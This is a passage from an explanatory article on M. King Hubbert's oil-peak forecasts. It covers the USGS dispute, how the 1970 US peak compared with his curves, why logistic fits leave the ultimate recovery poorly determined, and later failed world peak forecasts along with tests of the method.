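| 1982 | Logistic fit, drilling and linearization | 162 to 165 | past (1970) |

### The dispute with the Geological Survey

The 590 Gb estimate came from the USGS, whose assistant chief geologist at the time, Vincent McKelvey, gave it to Hubbert's committee as the official figure. Zapp's *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States* (1962) set out the Survey's case that the country's capacity to produce oil was far from its limit. Hubbert reported the estimate but rejected it because he could not reconcile it with the industry's records.

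McKelvey thought even 590 Gb was low. According to a table in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* (2005), he wrote to the Academy in July 1962 that Zapp had assumed a recovery factor of only 50%, when 75% to 85% was a reasonable expectation. His range would give a URR of 885 to 1,000 Gb for the same oil in place. In 1963 McKelvey and his Survey colleague D. C. Duncan published an estimate of 650 Gb.

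The two sides differed mainly over how much oil further drilling would find. Zapp reached his large total by assuming that new exploratory wells would find about as much oil per foot as earlier ones. Much of the country's sedimentary rock was still undrilled, so on this assumption most of the oil was still undiscovered. Hubbert tested the assumption in his 1967 study and found that the yield per foot had fallen to a fraction of its early level.

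How much this matters is easy to see with some round numbers. Zapp, Hendricks and Pepper (1963) wrote that it would take about 6 billion feet of additional exploratory drilling to turn the resources in their estimate into reserves. That is four times as much as American explorers had drilled by 1966. Suppose they had gone on to drill another 6 billion feet at home:

| Assumption about finds per foot | New oil (Gb) | Total, with the 136 Gb already found |
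|---|---|---|
| Steady at the average of all drilling up to 1966 (91 barrels) | 544 | 680 |
| Steady at the 1966 rate (35 barrels) | 211 | 347 |
| Falling as on Hubbert's curve | 32 | 168 |

The first line comes close to the Survey's 650 Gb. On Hubbert's curve, almost all of the extra drilling would be wasted.

Because explorers drill the best places first, Zapp and his co-authors at the Survey allowed for how attractive the unexplored rocks were compared with the explored ones. Hubbert doubted that anyone could judge this without drilling. The volume and porosity of the rock are fairly well known, but the share of the pore space that holds oil can vary by several orders of magnitude. By his figures, the Los Angeles basin contained about 4.7 million recoverable barrels per cubic mile of sediment, the Arabian Gulf basin 760,000, and the lower 48 states about 50,000. A geologist who picks the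 wrong comparison can therefore misjudge the amount of oil by a factor of ten or more.

Estimates of the total oil originally in the ground, recoverable or not, also differed. Hubbert wrote in 1959 that American reservoirs outside Alaska had contained 350 to 500 Gb. In *Resources of Oil, Gas, and Natural-Gas Liquids in the United States*, a 1965 USGS circular that followed much of Zapp's method, Hendricks put the figure at about 1,600 Gb for the whole country. But Hendricks expected only 400 Gb of this to be recoverable, which was already well below the Survey's earlier estimates.

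Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, compared Hubbert's method with the Survey's geological analogies in a computer model of the world oil industry, where they knew the true total. Hubbert's method could give an accurate estimate as early as twenty years before the model's peak, while the analogies overestimated the total. The result supports Hubbert's criticism of the analogies but is weaker evidence for his own method, because the simulated industry behaves only as its designers expected a real one to.

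By the mid-1970s other estimates were moving closer to Hubbert's but were still higher. In 1975 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the original stock of crude oil and natural-gas liquids at 249 Gb, with 113 Gb still to be discovered, as the magazine Resources reported. Hubbert's 1972 figure for undiscovered crude in the lower 48 states was 27 Gb. By 2005 Jean Laherrère, a French forecaster who used similar methods, put the URR of the lower 48 at about 230 Gb, according to Resilience. That is about 40% above Hubbert's final estimate, twice the margin he had allowed for, but much closer to his estimate than to McKelvey's.

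McKelvey became the Survey's director in 1971, and the Carter administration dismissed him in 1977. A 2014 conference abstract, *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, describes how officials used Hubbert's forecasts as a reason to deny subsidies to companies exploring for domestic oil and gas. According to the abstract, the "arrogant intransigence" of both Hubbert and McKelvey deprived the country of a balanced assessment. It also describes all of Hubbert's forecasts as too pessimistic, mainly because he did not foresee production from rocks that geologists then considered useless.

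### Scoring the forecast against 1970

American output peaked in November 1970 at about 10 million barrels a day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Hubbert later wrote that the yearly output figures from 1962 to 1972 showed no visible sign of a coming decline, and in his review of data up to 1972 he still called it an open question whether the small drop in 1971 was the start of one. Hubbert (1973), in *Survey of World Energy Resources*, stated the 1970 peak as a fact. He was confident because discoveries and proved reserves had turned down years earlier.

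Hubbert's 200 Gb curve from 1956 gave the correct date for the peak, but he also published other dates. The 150 Gb curve was five years early, and the 1959 forecast was six to eight years early. The 1962 logistic was two or three years early by his later calculation, though 1970 fell within the range he gave at the time. These forecasts were good by the standards of the subject, especially since most of the industry did not expect a peak for decades, but they were less exact than the story of a single successful prediction suggests.

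Hubbert predicted the height of the peak less accurately than its date. His 200 Gb curve peaked at 3 Gb a year, but the country produced 3.5 Gb, about 17% more. *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum column by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, puts the miss at nearly 20%. Hubbert's own figure for 1970, 3.24 Gb, counts only the lower 48 states and reduces the miss to 8%. His 1956 gas forecast was also closer on the date than on the height. American gas output peaked in 1973, only three years later than he predicted, but at 22.6 trillion cubic feet instead of 14 trillion.

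Smil is harsher about the decline. He calculates that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what Hubbert's symmetric curve indicated, but that ratio depends heavily on the choice of curve. American wells produced about 2.1 Gb in 2000. Logistic curves through the 1955 figures give about 0.7 Gb for 2000 with a URR of 150 Gb, and about 1.6 Gb with 200 Gb. Actual output was about three times the first forecast but only a third above the second, so 2.3 probably overstates the error of the 200 Gb curve, which peaked in 1970. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives a similar result for 2005, when output was 32% above Hubbert's upper curve but cumulative production was within 1% of it.

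Some of the excess came from Alaska, whose North Slope fields raised national output to a second, lower peak in the 1980s. Hubbert's later fits covered only the lower 48 states, where output fell from 3.24 Gb in 1970 to 2.45 Gb in 1979. Cumulative production was still close to the logistic curve he had fitted to data up to 1972, but cumulative discoveries and proved reserves had fallen well below their fitted curves. He therefore refitted the discovery data and lowered his URR from 170 Gb to about 163 Gb. Later production showed that this reduction, made several years after the peak, was in the wrong direction.

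### Why the American curve was nearly symmetric

Hubbert always denied that his method required a symmetric curve. He said the American data happened to be symmetric, and he expected output in general to end in a long exponential decline.

The oil analyst Richard Nehring argued in 2006 that the United States came closer to a symmetric discovery curve than any other major producer. Americans began exploring very early, in what turned out to be minor basins, with drills that could not go deep. Discoveries in the major basins reached full pace only between 1910 and 1950. This gave the curve a long, gradual rise to match its decline. Where companies arrive later with modern equipment, they may find the biggest fields almost at once, making the rise much steeper than the fall.

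Cavallo adds several economic conditions. American demand for oil grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 3.9% in the 1960s, which kept operators drilling. Markets and political rules were stable. Imports were cheap and available, and their share of demand rose from 15.6% in 1958 to 27% in 1972. Without imports, Cavallo thinks, domestic output might have peaked before 1966. Imports probably also helped the forecast by preventing a shortage that would have driven up prices and changed the pace of drilling before 1970.

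Hubbert also had unusually good data, partly because state agencies needed it to control production. The most important agency was the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry. To end the oil glut of the Depression, state and federal authorities set up prorationing, which limited output to expected demand. According to Cavallo, this kept prices at about 25 times the costs of the most efficient producers.

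The system was still in force when Hubbert made his forecasts, and the Commission kept more than half of Texas's producing capacity idle between 1957 and 1968. According to Cavallo, the country produced 7.1 million barrels a day around the time of the 1962 report, and operators could have produced another 3.6 million. The total of 10.7 million barrels a day is more than the country produced in the peak month of 1970. Some of this capacity was not usable, since the figure doesn't account for whether there were pipelines to carry the oil. Even so, American wells may have been able to produce more in 1962 than they ever did in that era.

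Prorationing, Texas's limits on well output, makes it hard to say that geology set the date of the 1970 peak. If Texas had let every well run freely in the 1950s, output would probably have risen higher and peaked earlier, as operators used up the same oil sooner. The limits saved some of that oil for the late 1960s. Consistent with this, output fell below Hubbert's curve after 1957 and then climbed steeply until 1970. Hubbert attributed this departure from his curve to the Suez crisis, later disturbances in the Middle East and the Vietnam War, but those events changed American output largely because there was idle capacity.

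The production limits cannot explain the decline after 1970, however. The idle capacity was gone by the early 1970s, and oil prices then rose several-fold. Drilling increased sharply, but new exploratory wells kept yielding less and output in the lower 48 states continued to drop. When an official at the 1980 symposium objected that Hubbert's estimates ignored price, Hubbert replied that operators could recover nearly all the oil if it sold at the price of pharmaceuticals, but that nobody would produce it as fuel once extraction took more energy than the oil contained. Geology and the techniques of the time probably account for a peak somewhere around the 1960s or early 1970s, and the Texas Railroad Commission's decisions help explain why it came as late as 1970.

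## 1965 to 1994: why the data did not fix the ceiling

Hubbert's 1962 fit put the ceiling for American oil at 170 Gb. In 1965 J. M. Ryan criticized the "limitations of logistic projections" in the Bulletin of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. In 1966 he extended the criticism to statistical forecasts of oil and gas reserves in general, and Hubbert published a reply the same year. The 1970 peak made Hubbert look right. But Laherrère later put the total for the lower 48 states at about 230 Gb, a third above the 1962 figure, even though the 1962 fit had missed the peak by only two or three years. The logistic equation explains how a fit can get the date nearly right and the total wrong, and why decades of good production figures left the ceiling so uncertain.

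### The gap between a logistic and its early exponential

On a logistic curve, cumulative production is Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date of the peak. Long before the peak the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is almost the same as

E(t) = K e^(r(t − m))

This is the exponential that production would follow if growth never slowed. Dividing Q by E gives

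Q/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − Q/K

so the shortfall, as a share of the exponential, is

(E − Q)/E = Q/K

A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling already reached. It is 10% below when a region has produced a tenth of its oil, and 50% below at the inflection point.

The 10% gap is hard to see because nobody knows the exponential E in advance. A forecaster has to estimate it from the same points that are bending away from it, and a slightly slower exponential fits those points closely. If r is 7% a year, a region needs nearly eleven years to go from 5% to 10% of its ceiling. An exponential that grows at 6.5% passes through both ends of that record and stays within about half a percent of the logistic in between. Even a 34-year record, from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, stays within 3% of an exponential that grows at 6.7%.

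The bend appears sooner in yearly output than in the cumulative total. Since output is rQ(1 − Q/K), its ratio to the output of the exponential is (1 − Q/K) squared. The shortfall is therefore 19% when cumulative output is a tenth of the ceiling and 75% at the peak. But yearly output also swings much more than the cumulative total. American crude output fell by 22% between 1929 and 1932, for reasons that had nothing to do with how much oil was left. Someone looking only at output could easily have mistaken that slump for a 19% shortfall caused by the ceiling, or mistaken such a shortfall for a slump.

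### How far a higher ceiling moves the peak

Suppose two forecasters agree about the early record, and so about r and E(t), but believe in different ceilings, K₁ and K₂. Both of their curves must start along the same exponential, which requires

K₁ e^(−r m₁) = K₂ e^(−r m₂)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the difference between their peak dates:

m₂ − m₁ = ln(K₂/K₁) / r

Raising the ceiling from K₁ to K₂ delays the peak by the time that exponential growth needs to multiply production by K₂/K₁. At 7% a year, raising the ceiling from 150 to 200 Gb adds ln(1.333)/0.07, or about four years. Doubling it to 300 Gb adds ten years, and even the Geological Survey's 590 Gb adds only about twenty.

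This largely explains why Hubbert predicted the date well. If 230 Gb is close to the truth, his ceiling of 170 Gb was 26% too low, but at his fitted growth rate of 6.87% an error of that size moves the peak by only 4.4 years. For the same reason, a correct date is weak evidence that the forecaster's ceiling was right. At 7% growth, a forecast can get the date right to within five years even if the true ceiling is 42% higher than forecast.

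The four-year delay applies only while a region has produced a small part of its oil. By mid-1955 the United States had already produced 51.3 Gb, and a curve with a higher ceiling still has to pass through that figure. If r stays at 7%, the delay becomes

ln[(K₂ − 51.3)/(K₁ − 51.3)] / r

which is 5.9 years for the step from 150 to 200 Gb. The oil that remains is now what counts, and it grows by half when the total grows by a third. If the curve also has to match the output of 1955, a higher ceiling forces r down, because the same output now has to come from a curve that has bent less. The delay then rises to 7.7 years.

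Slow growth lengthens the delay further. In a region where r is 2%, the original formula gives fourteen years for the same step. For the world, Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, calculate that one more Gb delays the peak of a simple logistic by only 4.7 days. The world used 1 Gb about every ten days in 2016. At 4.7 days per Gb, an extra 1,000 Gb would delay the peak by about thirteen years. Sorrell and Speirs conclude, pessimistically, that even generous totals do not postpone a world peak for long. Because the peak date depends so weakly on the total, a forecaster also learns little about the total by watching for the peak.

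### Many ceilings, one record

The table compares two logistic curves that both pass through the American figures for mid-1955, one with a ceiling of 150 Gb and the other with a ceiling of 300 Gb.

| Middle of | Cumulative, 150 Gb ceiling | Cumulative, 300 Gb ceiling | Output, 150 Gb ceiling | Output, 300 Gb ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 16.5 | 18.6 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| 1945 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 1.74 | 1.60 |
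| 1955 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 1965 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 2.69 | 3.34 |
| 1975 | 102.8 | 117.5 | 2.32 | 4.07 |

Over the twenty years before 1955, the two curves differ by at most about 2 Gb in cumulative production and by less than 9% in output. War, depression and the Texas limits on production moved actual output by more than that. To choose between the curves in 1955, an analyst would have needed to know what American output would have been in the 1930s and 1940s without those disturbances. By 1975, output on one curve is 75% higher than on the other.

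Waiting for more data helps less than one might expect. Cleveland and Kaufmann (1991), in *Forecasting ultimate oil recovery and its rate of production*, fitted a logistic curve to American production up to 1988, eighteen years after the peak. They tried different values of the URR and recorded the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in the data that the curve reproduces. Raising the URR from 160 to 250 Gb changed the adjusted R² only from 0.9880 to 0.9909. The country had produced roughly 150 Gb by then, so a URR of 160 Gb left only a few years of output in the ground, while 250 Gb left about thirty years. Because the adjusted R² was nearly the same in both cases, it is of little use for choosing a ceiling.

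R² is part of the problem. Any smooth curve that rises and levels off in about the right place will reproduce nearly all the variation in a series that does the same, so values of 0.98 or 0.99 are easy to get. The errors are also correlated. Output that is below the curve one year is usually below it the next, so thirty yearly figures carry much less information than thirty independent measurements. Fitting the cumulative total makes the errors harder to see, because each year's figure contains all the earlier ones. In 1955 the year's output was less than 5% of the running total, so an unexpected 10% change in output would have changed the total by less than half a percent. Sorrell and Speirs complain that the literature on curve fitting has mostly neglected such statistical questions.

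All of this assumes that the curve is a logistic. Wiorkowski (1981), in *Estimating Volumes of Remaining Fossil Fuel Resources*, dropped that assumption and fitted two flexible curves to cumulative US production. One was a generalized Richards curve, which can take the form of an exponential, a logistic or a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that slows earlier and more gradually). The other was a cumulative Weibull curve, which engineers often use to model when machine parts fail. The two fitted equally well, but the Richards curve gave a URR of 445 Gb and the Weibull gave 235 Gb. About 125 Gb had been produced by 1980, so the Richards curve implied nearly three times as much remaining oil as the Weibull.

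How can shape matter so much? In its usual form the Richards curve adds one parameter, n, to the logistic equation:

dQ/dt = rQ[1 − (Q/K)^n]

Even a confirmed inflection point fixes the ceiling only if the forecaster also knows the shape of the curve. Output peaks when Q/K, the fraction of the ceiling already produced, equals (1 + n)^(−1/n). For n = 1 the curve is the logistic, which peaks at 50% of the ceiling. For n = 2 the peak comes at 58%, and as n approaches zero the curve becomes a Gompertz, which peaks at 37%. By Hubbert's figures, cumulative production in the lower 48 states was about 91 Gb in mid-1970, the peak year. A forecaster who knew this figure exactly and knew that output had peaked would still get a URR of 158 Gb with n = 2, 182 Gb with the logistic and 248 Gb with the Gompertz. Hubbert's last estimate and Laherrère's both fall inside that range.

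Letting the data choose the curve's shape is the obvious remedy, but it can make estimates less accurate. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) reports 4,800 fits to simulated records of plant growth, some of which did not follow a logistic. In one test, with a strongly asymmetric true curve and a reading every twelve days, an ordinary logistic misdated the point of 10% growth by about fifteen days on average, always in the same direction. Freeing the shape parameter cut that bias to about five days, but the root-mean-square error rose from 16 to 22 days because the individual estimates scattered more widely. The 95% intervals contained the true date in 34.5% of runs with the fixed shape and 84% with the free one. When the true curve was a logistic, the extra parameter doubled the error at the 10% point but barely changed it at the midpoint.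 Readings on both sides of a midpoint fix its date well, but estimates are less reliable where the data are thin, and for oil that part of the curve was the future.

Sometimes forecasters must even choose which quantity to fit. Theodore Modis, a consultant who has used logistic curves for forecasting since the 1980s, shows in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting Microsoft's quarterly revenue and fitting its cumulative revenue lead to "dramatically different" forecasts. The choice depends on whether the forecaster sees the company as passing or permanent, and the revenue figures can't settle that. For oil, cumulative production is the natural choice because the stock is finite, but forecasters still don't know the total at which it will stop.

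### Errors in simulated data

Comparing old estimates with the outcome is a slow way to test a method, because nobody will know the true URR of a large region for decades. With simulated data, the person who generates them already knows the ceiling. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They generated points on S-curves, added random noise, and fitted a logistic by minimizing chi-square, the sum of squared gaps between points and curve with each gap divided by the uncertainty of its point. They varied the noise and the share of the curve that the points covered, and produced look-up tables for the likely error in each of the three parameters, K, r and m.

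Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is good to within 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the same 20% with 95% confidence, but the abstract of the original paper has 90%.) Modis applied the tables to world energy use in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024), and *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies them to American crude from traditional methods of extraction only:

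| Data | Share of the fitted curve covered | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Uncertainty of the midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, points within 10% | at least 50% | under 20% | not given | 90% |
| World energy use up to 2020 | 62% | 14% | 6 years | 90% |
| US crude, traditional extraction | 85% | 2.8% | 3 months | 95% |

The error shrinks quickly as more of the curve becomes available. But the tables measure only the error caused by random noise around a true logistic curve, and the American fit shows that this may be only a small part of the total error. That fit puts the midpoint in June 1976, give or take three months. Actual output peaked in November 1970, more than five years earlier, and Alaskan oil later interrupted the decline for a while. The three-month margin applies to the centre of the best-fitting symmetric curve, not to the date of peak production.

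Using the tables is also circular. To look up the error, a forecaster needs to know what share of the curve the data cover, and that share depends on the ceiling. Hubbert's 1962 fit put discoveries just past the halfway point, at 85 Gb out of 170, so the rule of thumb would allow a ceiling of up to about 204 Gb. If the real total was 230 Gb, the same 85 Gb was only 37% of it, and the rule did not apply. A ceiling that is too low makes the record look more complete than it is, so the forecaster looks up too small an error.

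Modis answers complaints about false assumptions by arguing that logistic growth is a natural law of competition for a limited niche. He says a forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning events of the kinds that occurred during the period of the data. New products from competitors don't upset a sales forecast, because competitors were launching new products all along. By this reasoning, a long oil record already includes the effect of ordinary improvements in drilling. The argument is fair for steady progress, and it explains why many logistic fits remain accurate through a lot of technical change. But it doesn't cover a technique whose effect has no precedent in the record. Restricting the American curve to traditional extraction leaves out shale, so the resulting ceiling, however precise, is no longer a ceiling on American oil.

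Some researchers hold that no ceiling estimated before the midpoint is trustworthy, according to *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of forecasting methods to which Modis contributed the pages on logistics. Sterman and Richardson's simulated oil industry is evidence against this view, because Hubbert's method could find the industry's true total as early as twenty years before the peak, when a logistic with r between 5% and 7% has covered only about 20% to 27% of its ceiling. But early success depends on an industry's records bending for the reason the method assumes, and the American record had also bent for several other reasons.

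### Why fits lean towards a low ceiling

Modis wrote in 2007 that he had found a consistent bias after doing 15,000 to 20,000 fits himself. He says that whatever program one uses, the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the constraints of the procedure allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He later wrote more cautiously in *Forecasting* that programs "may" yield fits that are "often" biased in this way. He bases the claim on experience and gives no derivation, but the logistic equation suggests where much of the bias comes from.

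In that equation only the ceiling can slow growth down. The growth rate of cumulative production is r(1 − Q/K), with r constant, so a fit has to count any fall in growth as progress towards K. Solving for the ceiling gives

K = Q / [1 − (P/Q)/r]

where P is yearly output. In mid-1955 P/Q was 4.72%. What the formula makes of this depends on the growth rate that the forecaster takes as the starting point:

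| Assumed early growth, r | Ceiling (Gb) | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 127 | 1960 |
| 7.0% | 157 | 1965 |
| 6.5% | 187 | 1970 |
| 6.0% | 240 | 1977 |
| 5.5% | 361 | 1988 |
| 5.0% | 908 | 2011 |

The 7.9% is the growth rate Hubbert found for output between 1880 and 1930. It gives a ceiling of 127 Gb, less than the 136 Gb he credited to known fields in 1967. Early growth was that fast, but part of the later slowdown came from the Depression, Texas's production limits and the tendency of young industries to grow faster than old ones. A least-squares fit can account for these effects only through K, so anything that slows growth without using up the resource lowers the estimated ceiling.

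The table also shows that the error is asymmetric. A half-percentage-point difference in growth changes the ceiling by 30 Gb at the top of the table and by 547 Gb at the bottom. As the ceiling rises, further increases change the fitted curve less and less, so programs cannot easily distinguish 361 Gb from 908 Gb, and Cleveland and Kaufmann's R² hardly changed.

Random noise can push the estimated ceiling up or down. Take a true ceiling of 200 Gb and suppose that output in 1955 had been 10% lower by chance, with r and Q unchanged. The formula would give 155 Gb. Had output been 10% higher, it would give 282 Gb, a larger error. The estimates lean low when a region is at an early stage, because the fits that err in the other direction are discarded. Suppose that the true ceiling is 1,000 Gb, so that 1/K is 0.001, and that noise shifts the estimate of 1/K by 0.004, upward or downward equally often.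 Half the time the forecaster gets 0.005, a ceiling of 200 Gb. The other half gives −0.003, a negative ceiling, which is meaningless and which nobody publishes. A program that requires K to be positive will run to the edge of its allowed range, and an analyst who sees this will probably conclude that the data do not yet support a logistic fit. The remaining fits all put the ceiling too low.

A program may not warn its user when a parameter has reached the limit set for it. In the simulated plant records, the software reported success for all 4,800 fits, although at least one parameter had reached its limit in 135 of them.

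Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This is usually the fit that weights recent points most heavily. The table above suggests why the remedy works. Heavy weights on recent points make the program estimate r from recent, slower growth, so it attributes less of the slowdown to the ceiling. This would have improved the forecast for American oil, since the totals near 160 Gb that Hubbert preferred were too low. But the forecaster must judge how high a ceiling is reasonable, and with the record of 1955 that judgment could have led to 240 Gb or 900 Gb.

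How to weight the data points is uncertain, because chi-square requires an error for each one. Modis points out that this error has little to do with careful record keeping. It is certain that no Nobel prizes were awarded in some years of the Second World War, but those years depart so far from the trend in the number of laureates that the fit has to treat them as noise. American oil output between 1957 and 1968 is similar. Operators metered it carefully, but Texas production limits held it well below what the wells could deliver.

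Modis used his correction when he forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast was 18% too low. Golden and Zantek published a criticism in 2004, and he replied that 18% was within the error his tables allow at 95% confidence for points uncertain by 10%. His defence is sound on its own terms, but it also means that an error of this size is ordinary under his method, even when the forecaster knows about the bias, corrects for it and has decades of reliable counts.

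## 1969 to 2018: repeated forecasts of a world peak, and tests of the method

Hubbert's method was harder to apply to the world than to the United States because the world had used a smaller share of its oil and many producing countries kept their field records secret. He nevertheless returned to the world peak in 1969 and 1977, and many others followed him. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, by Jones and Willms, cites a 2010 review in which the energy researcher Adam Brandt classified 45 mathematical models of oil depletion, most of them global. By 2010, several of the forecast peak dates had passed.

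### The dates and the totals behind them

Boyle and Bentley list the main forecasts. In 1969 Hubbert drew logistic curves for two possible totals of recoverable oil. With 1,350 billion barrels, world output would peak in 1990 at 65 million barrels a day, and with 2,100 billion it would peak in 2000 at 100 million. In 1977 he adopted an estimate of 2,000 billion barrels by Richard Nehring, who later became a critic of the method. A logistic curve with that total peaked in 1996, but he added that if the world held output flat instead, the plateau could last until 2035.

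The best-known later forecast came from Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had access to the confidential field database of the Geneva firm Petroconsultants. In a 1995 report for the firm, they estimated the world URR country by country. For known fields they used estimates that were as likely to be too low as too high, and reduced them where a field's declining output pointed to less oil. They then added the oil that explorers would probably still find, judging by past discoveries. They assumed that most countries' output would grow until half the URR had been produced, then fall each year by a fixed percentage of the remaining oil. They arrived at a world URR of 1,800 Gb and forecast a peak in about 2005. Scientific American published a summary for general readers, "The End of Cheap Oil", in 1998.

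Other forecasters used simpler methods. L. F. Ivanhoe assumed that the production curve would repeat the shape of the discovery curve some decades later. A. A. Bartlett used Gaussian bell curves, which look much like logistic ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) probably just looked for the year in which half of its assumed total of 2,300 Gb would have been produced. Two years later it switched to a USGS total of 3,345 Gb, which included natural-gas liquids and future reserve growth, and forecast no peak before 2020.

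Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, relied on Hubbert linearization and repeatedly had to move his forecast date, as Brian Towler recounts in the Oil & Gas Journal. Deffeyes first forecast a peak in August 2004. His second book, in 2005, moved it to late that year, and in 2006 he said it had happened on 16 December 2005. In 2010 he still dated the peak to 2005, citing the rise in the oil price, although output was growing.

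Jones and Willms add two failures from the following years. Mohr and Evans forecast a peak in 2013 from a URR of 2,200 Gb, with the caveat that it would come somewhat later if the total reached 3,000. Gallagher announced in 2010 that output had peaked the year before at 30.4 Gb, with a URR of 2,240 Gb. World output in 2016 was 35.2 Gb and still rising, if one counts all the liquids in BP's statistics. The last column of the table compares each forecast with that record:

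| Made | Forecaster | Method | What counted as oil | URR (Gb) | Peak | Output still rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Hubbert | Assumed total and height | Conventional | 1,250 | about 2000 | 16 years later |
| 1969 | Hubbert | Logistic | Conventional | 1,350 | 1990 | 26 years later |
| 1969 | Hubbert | Logistic | Conventional | 2,100 | 2000 | 16 years later |
| 1977 | Hubbert | Logistic | Conventional | 2,000 | 1996 | 20 years later |
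| 1995 | Campbell and Laherrère | Country by country | Conventional, without natural-gas liquids | 1,800 | about 2005 | 11 years later |
| 1996 | Ivanhoe | Mirror of discoveries | Conventional | about 2,000 | about 2010 | 6 years later |
| 1998 | IEA | Halfway point | Conventional | 2,300 | 2014 | 2 years later |
| 2000 | Bartlett | Gaussian curve | Probably conventional | 2,000 | 2004 | 12 years later |
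| 2000 | Bartlett | Gaussian curve | Probably conventional | 3,000 | 2019 | not yet due in 2016 |
| 2005 | Deffeyes | Linearization | Conventional, probably all oil | read off the line | 2005 | 11 years later |
| 2007 | Mohr and Evans | Model of discovery and production | Conventional | 2,200 | 2013 | 3 years later |

When a forecaster changed only the assumed total of recoverable oil, a larger total always gave a later peak. Hubbert's extra 750 Gb in 1969 delayed the peak by ten years, or 4.9 days per Gb, and Bartlett's extra 1,000 Gb delayed it by fifteen years, or 5.5 days per Gb. Both are close to the 4.7 days that Sorrell and Speirs calculated for a simple logistic. The link is much looser between forecasters. Hubbert, Bartlett and Ivanhoe all assumed about 2,000 Gb, but they forecast peaks in 1996, 2004 and 2010. That 14-year spread is nearly as wide as the 15-year delay Bartlett got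 by raising his total by half.

Much of that spread comes from forecasters' different assumptions about demand. Critics of the method often cite Harry Warman of BP, who in 1979 expected output outside the communist countries to peak in about 1985. Boyle and Bentley reply that Warman's resource figures were reasonable, but that he and Hubbert both wrongly assumed unrestrained growth just before demand fell in the 1980s.

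This defence is partly right. A logistic curve with a URR of 2,000 Gb peaks when the world has produced 1,000 Gb, which happened in about 2002 or 2003 by Jones and Willms's figures. So weak demand can account for six or seven years of the error in Hubbert's 1996 date. But output was still growing in 2016, so the other thirteen years or more must come from a URR that was too low, or from the rule that the peak falls at the halfway point.

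Deffeyes's date of 16 December 2005 makes sense only as the day cumulative world production passed half of an assumed URR. A 1% error in a URR of 2,000 Gb is 20 Gb, which moves the peak by three months at 4.7 days per Gb.

### Is the curve symmetric?

Until the mid-2000s nobody had tested the method's assumptions on a large set of regions. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, collected 139 production records running up to 2004, from single American states to whole continents. He fitted a Gaussian bell, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall to each record. He also fitted a version of each shape that let output fall at a different rate than it had risen. Brandt stressed that he was testing whether the assumptions matched history, not whether the method could predict.

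The symmetric curve did badly. Sorrell and Speirs report that output had risen faster than it was falling in more than 90% of the 74 regions in his data that were past their peaks. The median growth rate was 7.8% a year and the median decline was 2.6%. At those rates, output doubles in about nine years on the way up and takes about 27 years to halve on the way down, though Mohr and Evans (2008), in *Peak Oil*, describe the difference as slight.

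The consequences for the URR are large. Suppose that output grows exponentially at rate g to a peak of P barrels a year, and then declines exponentially at rate d. The oil produced before the peak is P/g and the oil produced after it is P/d, so

share of the URR produced by the peak = d / (g + d)

With Brandt's medians, the share of the total produced by the peak is 2.6/10.4, or 25%. A forecaster who waited for the peak and then doubled the oil produced so far would get half the true total. The 25% is a rough figure, because real peaks are rounder than this and the medians come from different regions. The lower 48 American states had produced about 40% of their oil when they peaked, if Laherrère's total of 230 Gb is right. Some forecasters had assumed the opposite asymmetry, with a peak at 60% of the URR.

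Laherrère had argued that if the more than 20,000 oil producers in the lower 48 states act independently, their combined output should approach a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. Brandt rejects this argument because producers respond to the same prices, regulations and transport costs, so they are not independent. He also objects that the theorem describes how often different values occur, while a production curve describes output over time. Output might still follow a bell curve, but the theorem is not a reason to expect one.

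### Would the method give the same answer later?

Sorrell and Speirs tested whether repeating a forecast with more data, or with a different curve, would give a similar total. They used records up to 2007 for ten oil regions, which they left unnamed because the data were confidential. They called two estimates consistent if they differed by less than 20% of the oil discovered in the region by 2007.

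Linearization gave consistent results in four of the ten regions, three of which were already past their peaks. In the other six, the points followed one straight line for some years and then shifted to another. The worst case was Region B, where successive lines gave estimates of total production equal to 14%, 67% and 559% of what the region had produced by 2007. Separating offshore from onshore fields did not help.

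They also fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to each region's discoveries. Every fit had an R² above 0.97, and the two curves' R² values differed by 0.001 on average. The curves' estimated totals differed by an average of 59% of the oil discovered by 2007, and the Gompertz total was higher in all ten regions. The gap was below 10% in half of the regions, but R² did not distinguish those regions from the others.

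Sorrell and Speirs point out that linearization will keep underestimating the URR of a region that follows a Gompertz curve. The size of the error is easy to derive. On a Gompertz curve the ratio of yearly output to cumulative production is

P/Q = c ln(K/Q)

where c is a constant. Plotted against Q, this is a curve that flattens as it falls. Its slope at any point is −c/Q, so a straight line that follows the latest data reaches zero at

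estimated URR = Q [1 + ln(K/Q)]

| Share of the true URR already produced | Estimated URR, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 37% (the peak) | 74% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 70% | 95% |

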